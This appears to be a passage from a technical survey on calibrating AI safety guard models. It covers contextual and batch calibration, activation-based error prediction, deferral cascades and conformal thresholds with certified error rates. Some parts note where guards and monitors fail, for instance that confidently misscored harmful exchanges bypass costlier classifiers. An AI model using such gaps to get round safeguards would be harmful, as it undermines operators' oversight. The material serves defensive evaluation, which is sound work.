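WildGuard gave the blank prompt a 0.5% probability of being unsafe. That is reasonable for a harmless prompt, but contextual calibration treats it as a strong bias towards "safe". It adds 5.3 to all of WildGuard's log-odds, which moves the effective threshold from 0.5 to 0.005. This change is almost certain to appear to help on a dataset with only harmful prompts, but on the OpenAI dataset, many safe prompts presumably scored above 0.005 and became confident false alarms.

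This explanation is an inference from the thresholds and class mixes, but the results for Aegis Defensive support it. Aegis Defensive assigned the blank prompt a 70.6% probability of being unsafe, so the correction raises its effective threshold to 0.706. Its ECE then rose on the two all-harmful datasets and fell on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, the opposite of WildGuard's pattern. Aegis Permissive assigned the blank prompt a probability close to even, 46.9%, and its average ECE hardly changed.

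Batch calibration has a different weakness. It sets the effective threshold at the batch's mean score, so unless all scores are identical, some inputs fall below the threshold and are labeled "safe" even if the whole batch is harmful. On the two all-harmful prompt sets, the correction raised ECE in 11 of 12 cases. Liu and colleagues suspect that shifts in the mix of labels cause this, and their results are consistent with that explanation. On the SafeRLHF responses, exactly half of which are harmful, batch calibration lowered ECE for seven guards and left the other two unchanged. On ToxicChat, where 13% of prompts are harmful, it raised ECE for all six guards.

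A deployed guard usually sees mostly benign traffic. In the previous section's example with 1% harmful traffic, only 8.3% of inputs that scored 0.9 were harmful. The mean score of that traffic is 0.19, so batch calibration would raise 0.9 to 0.98, further from the actual rate. The right correction subtracts log(99), or 4.6, from the log-odds and turns 0.9 into 0.083, but the operator has to know how rare harmful inputs are to calculate it.

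### Averaging over several prompts

A general model prompted to act as a guard can give quite different scores when its instructions change. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, measured this by having seven general vision-language models classify the same inputs under 15 wordings of the same task. The standard deviation of an input's 15 scores averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and the benchmark. None of the models is a dedicated guard, so the results are only indirect evidence about guards.

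Their label-free remedy is to average the 15 scores. Unlike the corrections above, averaging can change the order of the inputs. For example, if input A scores 0.9 under one prompt and 0.2 under another, while input B scores 0.8 and 0.7, A ranks higher under the first prompt but B has the higher average.

Averaging also limits the NLL from confident mistakes. If a harmful input scores 0.9 under one prompt and 0.1 under another, the NLLs are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The averaged score of 0.5 has an NLL of only 0.69. The NLL of the averaged score can never exceed the average NLL of the individual prompts, but it can exceed the NLL of the best one. Weng and colleagues found that averaging improved on the best individual prompt in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, even though they used the test labels to pick that prompt.

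The single prompts were weak baselines, though. In every combination, the prompt with the median NLL did worse than a constant score of 0.5. On UnsafeBench, which contains images, the average beat a constant equal to the training set's share of unsafe examples for six of the seven models. On HoliSafe-Bench, which pairs images with questions, it beat that constant for only two. Running the model 15 times per input also takes a lot of compute, although three prompts typically gave 60% of the gain in NLL and five gave 76%.

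With labelled data, a single prompt can be enough. Weng and colleagues tried each of the 15 prompts with temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, and chose the best combination of prompt and method by cross-validation on UnsafeBench's training examples. They fitted a correction to the average in the same way.

| Score | Model runs per input | NLL, UnsafeBench | NLL, HoliSafe-Bench |
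|---|---|---|---|
| Average, uncorrected | 15 | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| Best single prompt, corrected | 1 | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| Average, corrected | 15 | 0.566 | 0.651 |

The corrected single prompt beat the corrected average on UnsafeBench for all seven models. On HoliSafe-Bench, with nothing refitted, the corrected average did better for six of them. An operator whose labelled examples closely match live traffic can therefore use the single prompt and avoid 14 extra runs per input, while one who doubts the match has some reason to use the average.

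Better probabilities helped little at a strict threshold. With thresholds set for 5% false positives on the training data, the uncorrected average caught 29.7% of unsafe inputs on the UnsafeBench test set, and the single prompt chosen for that target caught 30.7%, both with false positive rates of about 6%. On HoliSafe-Bench, the same target produced false positive rates of 16% to 20%, with or without corrected scores.

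Choosing a prompt by NLL alone can yield one that ranks inputs worse than chance, as happened for two of the models. With those prompts, the models made more mistakes than with a typical prompt but were less confident in them, and lower confidence in mistakes reduces NLL.

### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

An operator with access to the guard's weights can use its activations as well as its scores. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) train small models on a frozen guard's activations to estimate whether each verdict is wrong, and reverse those that are probably wrong. They count a verdict as wrong if it contradicts the operator's written policy, which may differ from the policy the guard learned.

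The operator first labels a set of examples according to that policy. In the experiments, the language model GPT-5-Nano labelled them. For each example, the software reads the guard's hidden state at the point of decision, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama Guard 3. The operator then trains one logistic regression on these states to detect wrong "safe" verdicts and another to detect wrong "unsafe" verdicts, and calibrates the output of each with Platt scaling. In deployment, the guard's verdict determines which regression runs. If the estimated probability of an error exceeds 0.5, the system reverses the verdict.

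Fitting a separate regression for each verdict makes sense because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless, and these mistakes may have different warning signs. Sandoval and Topcu compared separate regressions with a shared one 60 times, across guards, datasets and random splits, and the separate ones agreed better with the policy every time.

| Guard | Dataset | Agreement with policy | Missed harmful items caught | False positive rate |
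|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard | PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver | PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver | WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

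The system creates a new miss when it wrongly reverses an "unsafe" verdict. The agreement figures include these misses, but the column of caught items doesn't subtract them.

GPT-5-Nano supplied the labels for both training and scoring, so part of the gain could come from copying its quirks. Sandoval and Topcu checked this by scoring the same verdicts against the datasets' human labels. Agreement still rose in four of the six cases, by as much as 10.3 percentage points for Beaver. On WildGuardMix, it fell slightly for Llama Guard 3 and from 98.7% to 95.7% for WildGuard. WildGuard's developers had trained it on that dataset's training data, so it already agreed with the human labels more closely than GPT-5-Nano did (93%), and the correction pulled its verdicts towards GPT-5-Nano's less accurate ones.

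The hidden state matters most for catching harm that the guard missed. When the regressions read only the guard's score, they caught 22% of Llama Guard 3's misses on PKU-SafeRLHF instead of 70%, and 6% of WildGuard's instead of 38%. Many missed items have confident "safe" scores, as safe items do, so the score does little to distinguish them.

An operator can use the same error estimates to detect changes in traffic. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor counts verdicts that look likely to be wrong and raises an alarm when the count stays above its normal level. To test it on Llama Guard 3, they held ten categories of harm out of the regressions' training data and mixed each category into a stream of WildGuardMix items, gradually raising its share to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. It also raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs without a new category. A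 standard statistical test on the guard's score distribution detected all 100 changes slightly later, at 13.4%, with no false alarms.

After an alarm, the operator labels up to 300 new items, refits the regressions and tests them on another 300. The update passes if the share of harmful items caught and the false positive rate are no more than five percentage points worse than before the change. After four failed attempts, the operator retrains the guard. In a separate set of 100 simulated episodes, 79 ended with an accepted update, and the median number of labels used was 600.

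An update could be accepted without improving on the old regressions. It caught a larger share of harmful items than they did in only 44 of those 79 episodes, and the median improvement was 1.4 percentage points. With 300 test items, the standard error of that share was between 3 and 7 points, about as large as the tolerance. Sandoval and Topcu retrained the guard in only one of the remaining episodes. On a larger test set, the unretrained guard with refitted regressions also passed, so the retraining may not have been necessary. Two of five longer simulations, each with several new categories in a row, ended when a later category failed to set off the alarm.

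Customers of a closed guard can't read its hidden state. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) instead give the input and the guard's verdict to a separate model, which predicts whether the verdict is correct. They designed this for services whose privacy rules prevent staff from reading users' messages, so the separate model has to learn from other data. To imitate this, they trained the model on 12 of 13 public datasets at a time and tested it on the one left out.

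They tested three open guards and showed the correctness model only the guards' verdicts. On average, Granite Guardian 3.1 2B was right on 58% of inputs, Qwen3Guard 8B on 68% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B on 69%. GPT-5.4, prompted with ten examples, best predicted whether the verdicts were correct. Its most accurate versions were right 84% of the time for Granite Guardian, 79% for Qwen3Guard and 83% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

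These gains may reflect GPT-5.4's ability more than anything about the guards. With only two labels, knowing that a verdict is wrong means knowing the right one, so GPT-5.4 is in effect classifying the input itself. An operator who can run it on every input could use it as the guard. The cheaper versions are more useful as corrections, but they gained less. Compared with assuming the guard is always right, a fine-tuned Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters was 15, 8 and 7 percentage points more accurate for the three guards. A small neural network that takes a numerical summary of the text as input gained 14 points for Granite Guardian but only 3 and 1 for the other two.

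The predicted probabilities were poor on unfamiliar data, where every correctness model that produced them had an average ECE above 20%. The models were better at ranking verdicts by reliability. Faulkner and colleagues could keep the 24% to 36% of each guard's verdicts that the best model ranked as most reliable, with an error rate of at most 10% among those kept. They took these figures from the test results, so an operator who picks a cutoff in advance could do worse.

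Only some of these methods require no training. Averaging prompts requires no fitting. Sandoval and Topcu train two regressions with a few thousand parameters each, and most versions of CorrectGuard train a neural network or fine-tune a language model, so "training-free" applies only to the guard in those methods. The GPT-5.4 version of CorrectGuard trains no weights but adds a model much larger than most guards.

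### Deferring to a larger guard

An operator can also use corrected scores to decide which inputs to check with a larger guard. In a cascade, a small guard scores every input, and the system sends the uncertain ones to the larger guard. If the small guard's score p is a true probability, its verdict at a threshold of 0.5 is wrong with probability equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. The operator can compare that risk with the cost of running the larger guard.

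*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (ICML 2026) tested this idea with 18 guards from four families on ten benchmarks. The guards' ECEs ranged from 6% to 28% before correction. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression brought them below 2.5% in most cases, much better than Liu and colleagues achieved with a temperature fitted on XSTest. Fitting on data closer to the test sets would explain much of the gap.

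A cascade from a 2-billion-parameter guard to an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy at 55% lower cost. If cost is proportional to size, running the small guard on every input costs 25% as much as running the larger one. The cascade's total is 45%, so the other 20% would come from sending about one input in five to the larger guard.

However, low ECE doesn't guarantee good deferrals. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) studied a cascade from the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 to the 8-billion version. Deferral is useful only when the small guard is wrong and the large one is right, which was true of 5.1% of examples in WildGuardMix. Deferring exactly those examples would have given an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the small guard alone and 0.71 for the large one.

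Their baseline defers whenever the entropy of the small guard's score exceeds 0.5 bits, which means whenever the score lies between about 0.11 and 0.89. They measured how well each method picked out the useful deferrals, again as an F1, averaged over six datasets:

| Deferral rule | F1 for choosing deferrals |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected score | 0.35 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.17 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.29 |
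| Batch calibration | 0.20 |
| Trained router | 0.50 |

All three corrections made the choice worse. For temperature scaling, the fixed cutoff is probably responsible. Dividing the log-odds moves more scores into the band between 0.11 and 0.89 but doesn't change which inputs are the most uncertain, so a new cutoff would restore the original choices. By contrast, adding a constant keeps the order from safest to most harmful but changes which scores lie closest to 0.5, and therefore which inputs the system defers first.

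The best-performing router is another trained model, a small neural network that reads the 1-billion-parameter guard's final hidden layer. Lee and colleagues argue that even perfect calibration can't replace it, because a small guard's uncertainty doesn't show whether the larger guard would do better. Some inputs are hard for both, and deferring them to the larger guard costs money without correcting anything. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) reports a compatible result for routing between other kinds of models, where ranking quality, more than miscalibration, limited how many inputs the cheaper model could handle.

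Some cascades defer suspicious inputs instead of uncertain ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a system for blocking jailbreaks in production, light classifiers screen all traffic and send suspicious exchanges to more expensive classifiers. The choice of which exchanges to defer depends only on how the light classifiers rank them, so correcting their scores and moving the cutoff to match would leave that choice unchanged. Deferring this way saves money when most traffic is plainly harmless, but harmful exchanges that the light classifiers confidently score as harmless never reach the more expensive ones.

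The share of inputs that a cascade escalates can also change with the traffic. *UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence cutoff so that a small guard would handle at least 80% of development examples itself. On three other benchmarks, it handled only about two-fifths, and a larger guard or a human would have had to review the rest. A version trained with calibration in its objective handled about three-quarters.

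## How is a blocking threshold chosen so that an error rate is bounded?

The system needs a blocking threshold whether or not an operator corrects the guard's scores. The obvious method, setting the threshold so that the calibration set shows exactly the target error rate, does not reliably keep the error rate on new traffic within the target. With 500 benign inputs and a target false positive rate of 1%, this method puts the threshold between the fifth- and sixth-highest scores, so the system blocks five of the 500. On new traffic from the same source, the false positive rate then exceeds 1% about half the time. The chance is 44% if the threshold sits just below the fifth-highest score and 62% if it sits at the sixth-highest.

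The highest scores in a calibration set depend partly on chance. If they are unusually high, the threshold ends up higher than it needs to be, and if they are unusually low, it ends up too low and the system blocks too much. In both cases, the operator measures an error rate of 1% on the calibration set. A certificate states that an error rate is below a target under given assumptions, so it has to include a margin for this variation.

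### The split-conformal threshold

The simplest certificate assumes only that the benign calibration scores and the score of a new benign input are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are inputs drawn at random without replacement from a pool.

Let n be the number of benign calibration scores and α the target false positive rate. Compute

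k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and block every input that scores above the k-th smallest calibration score. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present this rule as a form of outlier detection. It belongs to split conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to put error bounds on a finished model.

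The proof is short. Add the new benign score to the n calibration scores and sort all n + 1, assuming for now that there are no ties. Because the scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. The system blocks it only if its rank is above k, and there are n + 1 − k such ranks. Therefore

P(blocked) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where the inequality holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Ties can only lower this probability, since the system lets through any input that ties with the threshold.

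With n = 500 and α = 1%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 495.99, which rounds up to k = 496. The threshold is the 496th-lowest score, which leaves four calibration examples above it, one fewer than 1% of 500. The probability of blocking a new benign input is at most 5/501, or 0.998%. At the same α, with fewer than 99 benign examples, k is n + 1, so no such score exists and the rule blocks nothing.

To keep the miss rate at or below α, the operator sets the threshold using the scores of m harmful examples. The operator rounds (m + 1)α down to get j, then blocks every input that scores at or above the j-th smallest of those scores. A new harmful input falls below this threshold with probability at most j / (m + 1), which is no more than α. With 500 harmful examples and a target miss rate of 1%, j is 5 and the system lets four of the examples through.

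Each rule uses examples from only one class. A bound on the overall error rate would be much weaker, because if 1% of traffic is harmful, a system that lets everything through has an error rate of only 1%.

### Marginal and high-probability guarantees

The 0.998% in the example is an average over calibration sets as well as over inputs, so it is a marginal guarantee. The operator has only one calibration set, and the resulting threshold may have a higher or lower false positive rate.

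When the draws are independent and have no ties, the realised false positive rate follows a Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution, which is Beta(5, 496) here. Replacing each benign score with its percentile among all benign traffic turns the calibration scores into n independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and the realised rate is 1 minus the k-th smallest of them. Its mean is 0.998%, but it exceeds 1% for 44% of calibration sets and about 1.8% for one in twenty.

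A high-probability guarantee instead bounds the rate of the threshold in use, except for a small fraction δ of calibration sets. Suppose the threshold leaves j calibration examples above it. Its realised rate exceeds α only if at most j of the n examples came from the highest-scoring fraction α of benign traffic. The number that come from this fraction follows a binomial distribution, so the operator chooses the largest j for which

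P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ j) ≤ δ.

With n = 500, α = 1% and δ = 5%, the probability is 4.0% for j = 1 and 12.3% for j = 2, so at most one example can be above the threshold.

| Calibration examples above the threshold | Average realised rate | Chance that the rate exceeds 1% | Rate exceeded by one set in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (obvious rule) | 1.20% | 62% | 2.1% |
| 4 (marginal guarantee) | 1.00% | 44% | 1.8% |
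| 1 (95% high-probability guarantee) | 0.40% | 4% | 0.9% |

The stricter guarantee reduces detection because it raises the threshold from the 496th score to the 499th. Its binomial calculation also requires independent draws, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. The marginal rule is enough for an operator who calibrates hundreds of separate deployments and cares about their average error rate, but an operator who has promised a single customer a rate below 1% needs the high-probability rule.

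Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. In their example, the target error rate is 10% and the realised rate usually falls between 8% and 12%. With a target of 1%, the same number of examples gives a realised rate between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine calibration sets in ten, which is a much wider range relative to the target.

### How coarse scores limit the rule

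*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied the marginal rule to email filtering. None of its three classifiers was a guard model, but two were general language models that returned a score on request, as some guards do. The study used 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration, and 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails for testing.

Their software turns each score s into a conformal p-value:

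p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

A new email's p-value is the share of legitimate emails, counting the new one, that look at least as suspicious as it does. Acting when p ≤ α gives the same decisions as the split-conformal threshold, but one p-value can serve several tiers. The system clears an email if p is above 0.10, sends it to an analyst if p is between 0.01 and 0.10, sends it to a specialist if p is between 0.005 and 0.01, and blocks it automatically if p is 0.005 or below. In the marginal sense, at most 10% of legitimate emails reach an analyst or a stricter tier, and at most 0.5% are blocked.

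The table compares the rule with a threshold chosen on a separate validation set, both for a 1% target.

| Classifier | Distinct scores | Validation threshold: false positives | Caught | Conformal threshold: false positives | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

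Temperature scaling changed none of the validation results, and isotonic regression changed only BERT's, raising its false positive rate to 1.3%. Neither correction creates new places to put a threshold.

Bista and colleagues credit the conformal rule with keeping all three classifiers within the target, but the rule makes only a tiny allowance for chance here. With 2,000 calibration emails, it leaves at most 19 above the threshold, while the obvious rule would leave 20. Bad luck can't explain Claude's 4.0% either. If the true rate was near 4%, about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails should have been above the threshold, and it was practically impossible to meet the target of 17 or fewer.

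A more likely cause is how the software handled scores equal to the threshold. If 0.8% of legitimate emails scored above some value and 4.0% scored at or above it, that value is the 99th percentile. The false positive rate is then 0.8% if the software blocks only higher scores and 4.0% if it also blocks ties. GPT-4o's figures fit the same explanation. An operator with coarse scores should check whether the system blocks inputs that score exactly at the threshold.

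GPT-4o's recall was low because its scores were too coarse to offer a threshold just under the target false positive rate. The threshold with a false positive rate of 0.1% missed 43.6% of unwanted emails, and the next one exceeded the target at 1.5%. Breaking ties at random raised the share caught to 80.0%, with a false positive rate of 1.1% on the test set, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on a random number. Averaging GPT-4o's scores over three runs with random sampling produced 105 distinct values and caught 73.2% at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

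The group also drew smaller calibration sets for BERT from the original 2,000 emails. With 100 emails, the false positive rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 percentage points. These figures understate the variation, because larger samples from the same 2,000 emails overlap heavily.

### Certifying a fixed threshold and counting the examples

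The Clopper–Pearson bound applies when the threshold is already fixed and the operator wants to know how bad its error rate could be. Suppose the guard misses x of m independent harmful examples that played no part in choosing the threshold. At confidence 1 − δ, the miss rate is at most

U = the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(x + 1, m − x).

U is also the highest miss rate at which the probability of x or fewer misses is at least δ. Computing the bound requires only verdicts, and the same method bounds the false positive rate if benign examples replace the harmful ones.

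If the guard misses nothing, the formula simplifies to U = 1 − δ^(1/m). A guard with a true miss rate of α catches all m examples with probability (1 − α)^m. To certify a miss rate of α at 95% confidence, the operator needs enough examples to bring this probability down to 5%. For a 1% miss rate, that takes 299 harmful examples, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. For 0.1%, it takes 2,995. Each observed miss raises the requirement:

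| Misses observed | Examples needed for 5% | For 1% | For 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

Operators can't control how many examples a guard misses, so they should collect more than the minimum of 299. A guard with a true miss rate of 0.5% catches all 299 only 22% of the time, so it will usually fail a test that allows no misses, even though its miss rate is below the 1% limit.

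*SALLIE* (2026) reports bounds of this kind for a jailbreak detector that reads a model's hidden states. One version missed none of 646 attacks that used images, which gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the miss rate. Zero false positives on 460 benign inputs gave an upper bound of 0.80% on the false positive rate. Both bounds are the upper ends of two-sided 95% intervals. For an operator who needs only an upper limit, the one-sided formula above gives 0.46% and 0.65%. The developers had selected settings with a false positive rate of at most 0.1% on validation data, but 460 inputs are far too few to confirm that rate.

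Small calibration sets have the same problem. In one setting, *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors that read model internals, used 200 prompts to calibrate thresholds for false positive rates of 1% and 5%. Even if the threshold is set just above the highest of the 200 scores, there is a 13% chance that the true false positive rate exceeds 1%, so 200 prompts are too few to certify a 1% rate with 95% confidence. The evaluation measured the actual rate on other prompts instead of certifying it.

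### Testing many settings on the same data

An operator who tests many thresholds and keeps the best one can't apply Clopper–Pearson to it as if it were the only candidate, because some thresholds will look safe by luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a problem of multiple hypothesis testing. Their method has three steps:

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data. For each one, take as the null hypothesis that its error rate is above α.
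2. Compute a p-value for each setting. If x of n examples are errors, the p-value is P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ x). For losses anywhere between 0 and 1, the method uses a more general bound.
3. Certify the settings whose null hypotheses a multiple-testing procedure rejects, keeping the chance of even one false rejection at or below δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting then has an error rate of at most α. The operator can pick whichever certified setting performs best on another measure, even when choosing with the same data, without weakening the guarantee. If no setting passes, there is no certificate.

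The simplest procedure is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds tested. The more thresholds are tested, the harder it is for any of them to pass. With 500 benign examples and α = 1%, a threshold with no false positives has a p-value of 0.0066. If 100 thresholds are tested at a total δ of 5%, each needs a p-value of at most 0.0005, so none can pass. With the same data and δ, a threshold with no false positives passes only if at most seven thresholds are tested.

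Fixed-sequence testing avoids this drawback by ordering the thresholds in advance, from strictest to most permissive. It tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. In the same example, thresholds pass if they produce zero or one false positives, and the first to produce two fails. This gives the same result as the high-probability rule above. The extra steps are useful when the system has more than one threshold, such as a cascade with one cutoff for deferral and another for blocking, or when the operator wants to bound several error rates at once.

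Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, use the method where there is no threshold to adjust. They study general models that are prompted to act as guards and answer only "block" or "allow", so an operator can change only the wording of the prompt. The simpler of their two methods generates N prompts from training data and certifies each on held-out attacks, using a Clopper–Pearson bound with δ divided by N. It then selects the certified prompt that blocks the fewest benign inputs.

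With 20 candidate prompts, a prompt that misses no attacks must be tested on 117 of them to certify a miss rate of at most 5%, compared with 59 for a single candidate. The paper reports that certified prompts stayed within the target miss rate on held-out tests from four datasets covering prompt injection, system prompt leaks and disclosure of sensitive information. It also bounds how much more benign traffic the selected prompt could block than the best certified one, but this bound is loose, allowing a gap of 11.6 percentage points with 20 prompts, 1,000 benign examples and 95% confidence. A second method reuses the certification data while rewriting the prompts, so it needs extra protection to remain valid.

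### When some errors are worse than others

Conformal risk control extends the marginal guarantee from error rates to average losses. The operator gives each example a loss between 0 and 1, where lowering the threshold never increases the loss, and chooses the highest threshold t for which

(L₁(t) + … + L_n(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here L_i(t) is the loss on calibration example i, and the added 1 is the worst possible loss on the new input. The expected loss on a new input is then at most α. Setting the loss to 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch gives the earlier rule for miss rates.

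Suppose instead that missing a request for weapon instructions has a loss of 1 and missing a mild insult has a loss of 0.2. With 500 harmful examples and α = 0.01, the total calibration loss can be at most 4.01. The threshold may therefore miss up to four requests for weapon instructions, up to twenty mild insults, or a mixture within that limit.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a short proof that the expected loss on a new input is at most α. If the operator knew the loss on the new input, they could choose the highest threshold that kept the average loss over the n calibration examples and the new input at or below α. By exchangeability, the expected loss on the new input at that threshold would also be at most α. The actual rule uses the largest possible loss for the new input, so it gives the same threshold or a lower one. Lowering the threshold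 never increases the loss, so the bound still holds.

The last step fails for some useful measures, such as the share of blocked inputs that are benign, which can go up or down as the threshold falls. The original method can then miss its target by any amount. Angelopoulos proves bounds for such losses too, but they can require a large margin. With 1,000 independent examples and 101 candidate thresholds, his bound for general losses adds about 7.5 percentage points to α, which is far too much for a 1% target.

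*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses conformal risk control to decide when a helpful model, the Primary, needs supervision from a more cautious one, the Guardian. The Primary scores a list of possible answers, and the system keeps every answer whose score is within λ of the highest. If only one answer is kept, the system returns it. Otherwise, the Guardian picks from the kept answers. The loss is the Guardian's highest score among all the answers minus its highest score among the kept ones.

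For example, suppose the Primary scores three answers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the Guardian scores them 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0. With λ = 0.05, the system returns the first answer and the loss is 0.8. With λ = 0.2, the Guardian selects the second answer from the first two, and the loss falls to 0.1. Calibration finds the smallest λ that meets the loss target, so the system uses the Guardian as rarely as possible.

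The method needs a few hundred logged examples and no access to logits. Overman and Bayati tested it with GPT-4.1 models on two question-answering benchmarks and on PKU-SafeRLHF, and report higher accuracy than routing questions at random for the same cost. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over possible calibration sets. Once the operator has fixed λ from one calibration set, the long-run loss can settle above α, so Overman and Bayati overstate the guarantee when they describe it as a limit on the long-run frequency of bad outcomes. The loss is also calculated from the Guardian's own scores, so a harmful answer that the Guardian rates as safe doesn't count against the limit.

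### Covering every threshold at once

Customers of one guard may want different thresholds, or an operator may want to change a threshold later after looking at the results. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers every possible threshold with one statement. In its one-sided form, for independent examples and δ of at most 0.5, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true false positive rate ≤ observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

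at all thresholds simultaneously. The operator can choose any of them, using the same data, and the bound still holds.

The drawback is that the margin stays the same size at every threshold. With 500 examples and 95% confidence, it is 5.5 percentage points. This is not much worse than the 3.7 points that a bound for a single threshold would add near an observed rate of 50%, but it is very wasteful at the low rates required of guards. Certifying a 1% false positive rate with no observed false positives takes 14,979 benign examples, 50 times as many as Clopper–Pearson requires for one fixed threshold. An operator who needs only three thresholds can do better by fixing their target rates in advance and certifying each at δ/3.

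*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) also covers the whole range of thresholds, but estimates the error rates without certifying them. Berlin works at Cisco, which often retrains its security classifiers. A new version's scores can have a different range, so an old threshold may block far more or far fewer inputs. His software sorts the scores of benign inputs, estimates the false positive rate at each one, and converts raw scores to a fixed scale. On this scale, 0.30 always corresponds to a false positive rate of 1%, 0.50 to 0.1% and 0.70 to 0.01%. Customers can keep a threshold of 0.50 when the model changes, because each release comes with a new conversion.

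If the system blocks everything at or above the k-th highest of n benign scores, it blocks k/n of those examples, but on average it will block k/(n + 1) of new benign inputs. Berlin's software labels each score with the median rate instead, which is close to this average. At a target of 0.1% with 50,000 examples, the correction changes the label by about 0.6% of its value, while sampling error is about 28%, so collecting more benign data helps far more than refining the formula.

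One planning rule for the number of benign examples is n ≈ 4 / (r²p), where p is the target rate and r is the acceptable relative error at 95% confidence. For a relative error of 50%, this gives 16/p, the rule Cisco recommends in its blog post on the method. For a target of 0.1%, that means 16,000 examples, or 64,000 for a relative error of 25%. The 16,000 figure is more than five times the 2,995 needed to certify that the rate is below 0.1%, because an estimate also has to rule out a rate far below the target, and because the certificate assumes no errors occur.

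Berlin tested the method on credit card fraud, not on a guard. He calibrated a simple classifier on 59,706 legitimate transactions and tested it on another 139,315. Targets of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% produced false positive rates of 10.05%, 1.02%, 0.10% and 0.0093%. The last rate is based on only 13 flagged transactions, and its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. The paper is also inconsistent about very low rates. According to its limitations section, 24 calibration transactions tied for the highest score, which would rule out any calibration rate between zero and 0.04%, but its results include a calibration rate of 0.01%.

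The software uses median rates, so the true rate will exceed the stated one for about half of all calibration sets. That is acceptable for keeping alert volumes steady between releases, but an operator who has promised a maximum rate needs an additional margin.

### Calibrating on benign traffic alone

Berlin sets thresholds from benign examples only, as do Bista and colleagues. Benign traffic is plentiful, while attacks are rare and hard to sample. Cisco says attacks usually make up less than 0.1% of traffic and points out that a collection of known attacks covers only past ones. Attackers change their methods when a detector improves, but legitimate users have no such reason to change. New attacks don't affect a bound on the false positive rate as long as benign traffic stays the same.

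A threshold chosen to bound false positives does not bound missed attacks. A guard that assigned scores at random would satisfy a 1% false positive guarantee while letting through about 99% of attacks. Detection rates vary widely among real classifiers. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, a threshold calibrated for 10% false positives on Wikipedia comments caught 70% of the toxic ones. Berlin's fraud detector caught 83% of fraud at a 0.1% false positive rate. The operator has to measure detection separately, using whatever attacks are available, and may have to reject a classifier even though its threshold is valid, as Bista and colleagues did with GPT-4o's single-run scores.

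Choosing the threshold from benign data doesn't require building the detector from benign data. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) build detectors from benign data that flag inputs whose activations look unlike those of safe text. On Llama 3 8B, the better of their two main detectors ranked a random unsafe input above a random safe one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.2% for a linear probe trained on both classes. On the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the figures were 79.4% and 98.2%. An operator with a frozen guard doesn't have to accept this drop in performance, because the guard has already learned from harmful examples and only the threshold comes from benign ones.

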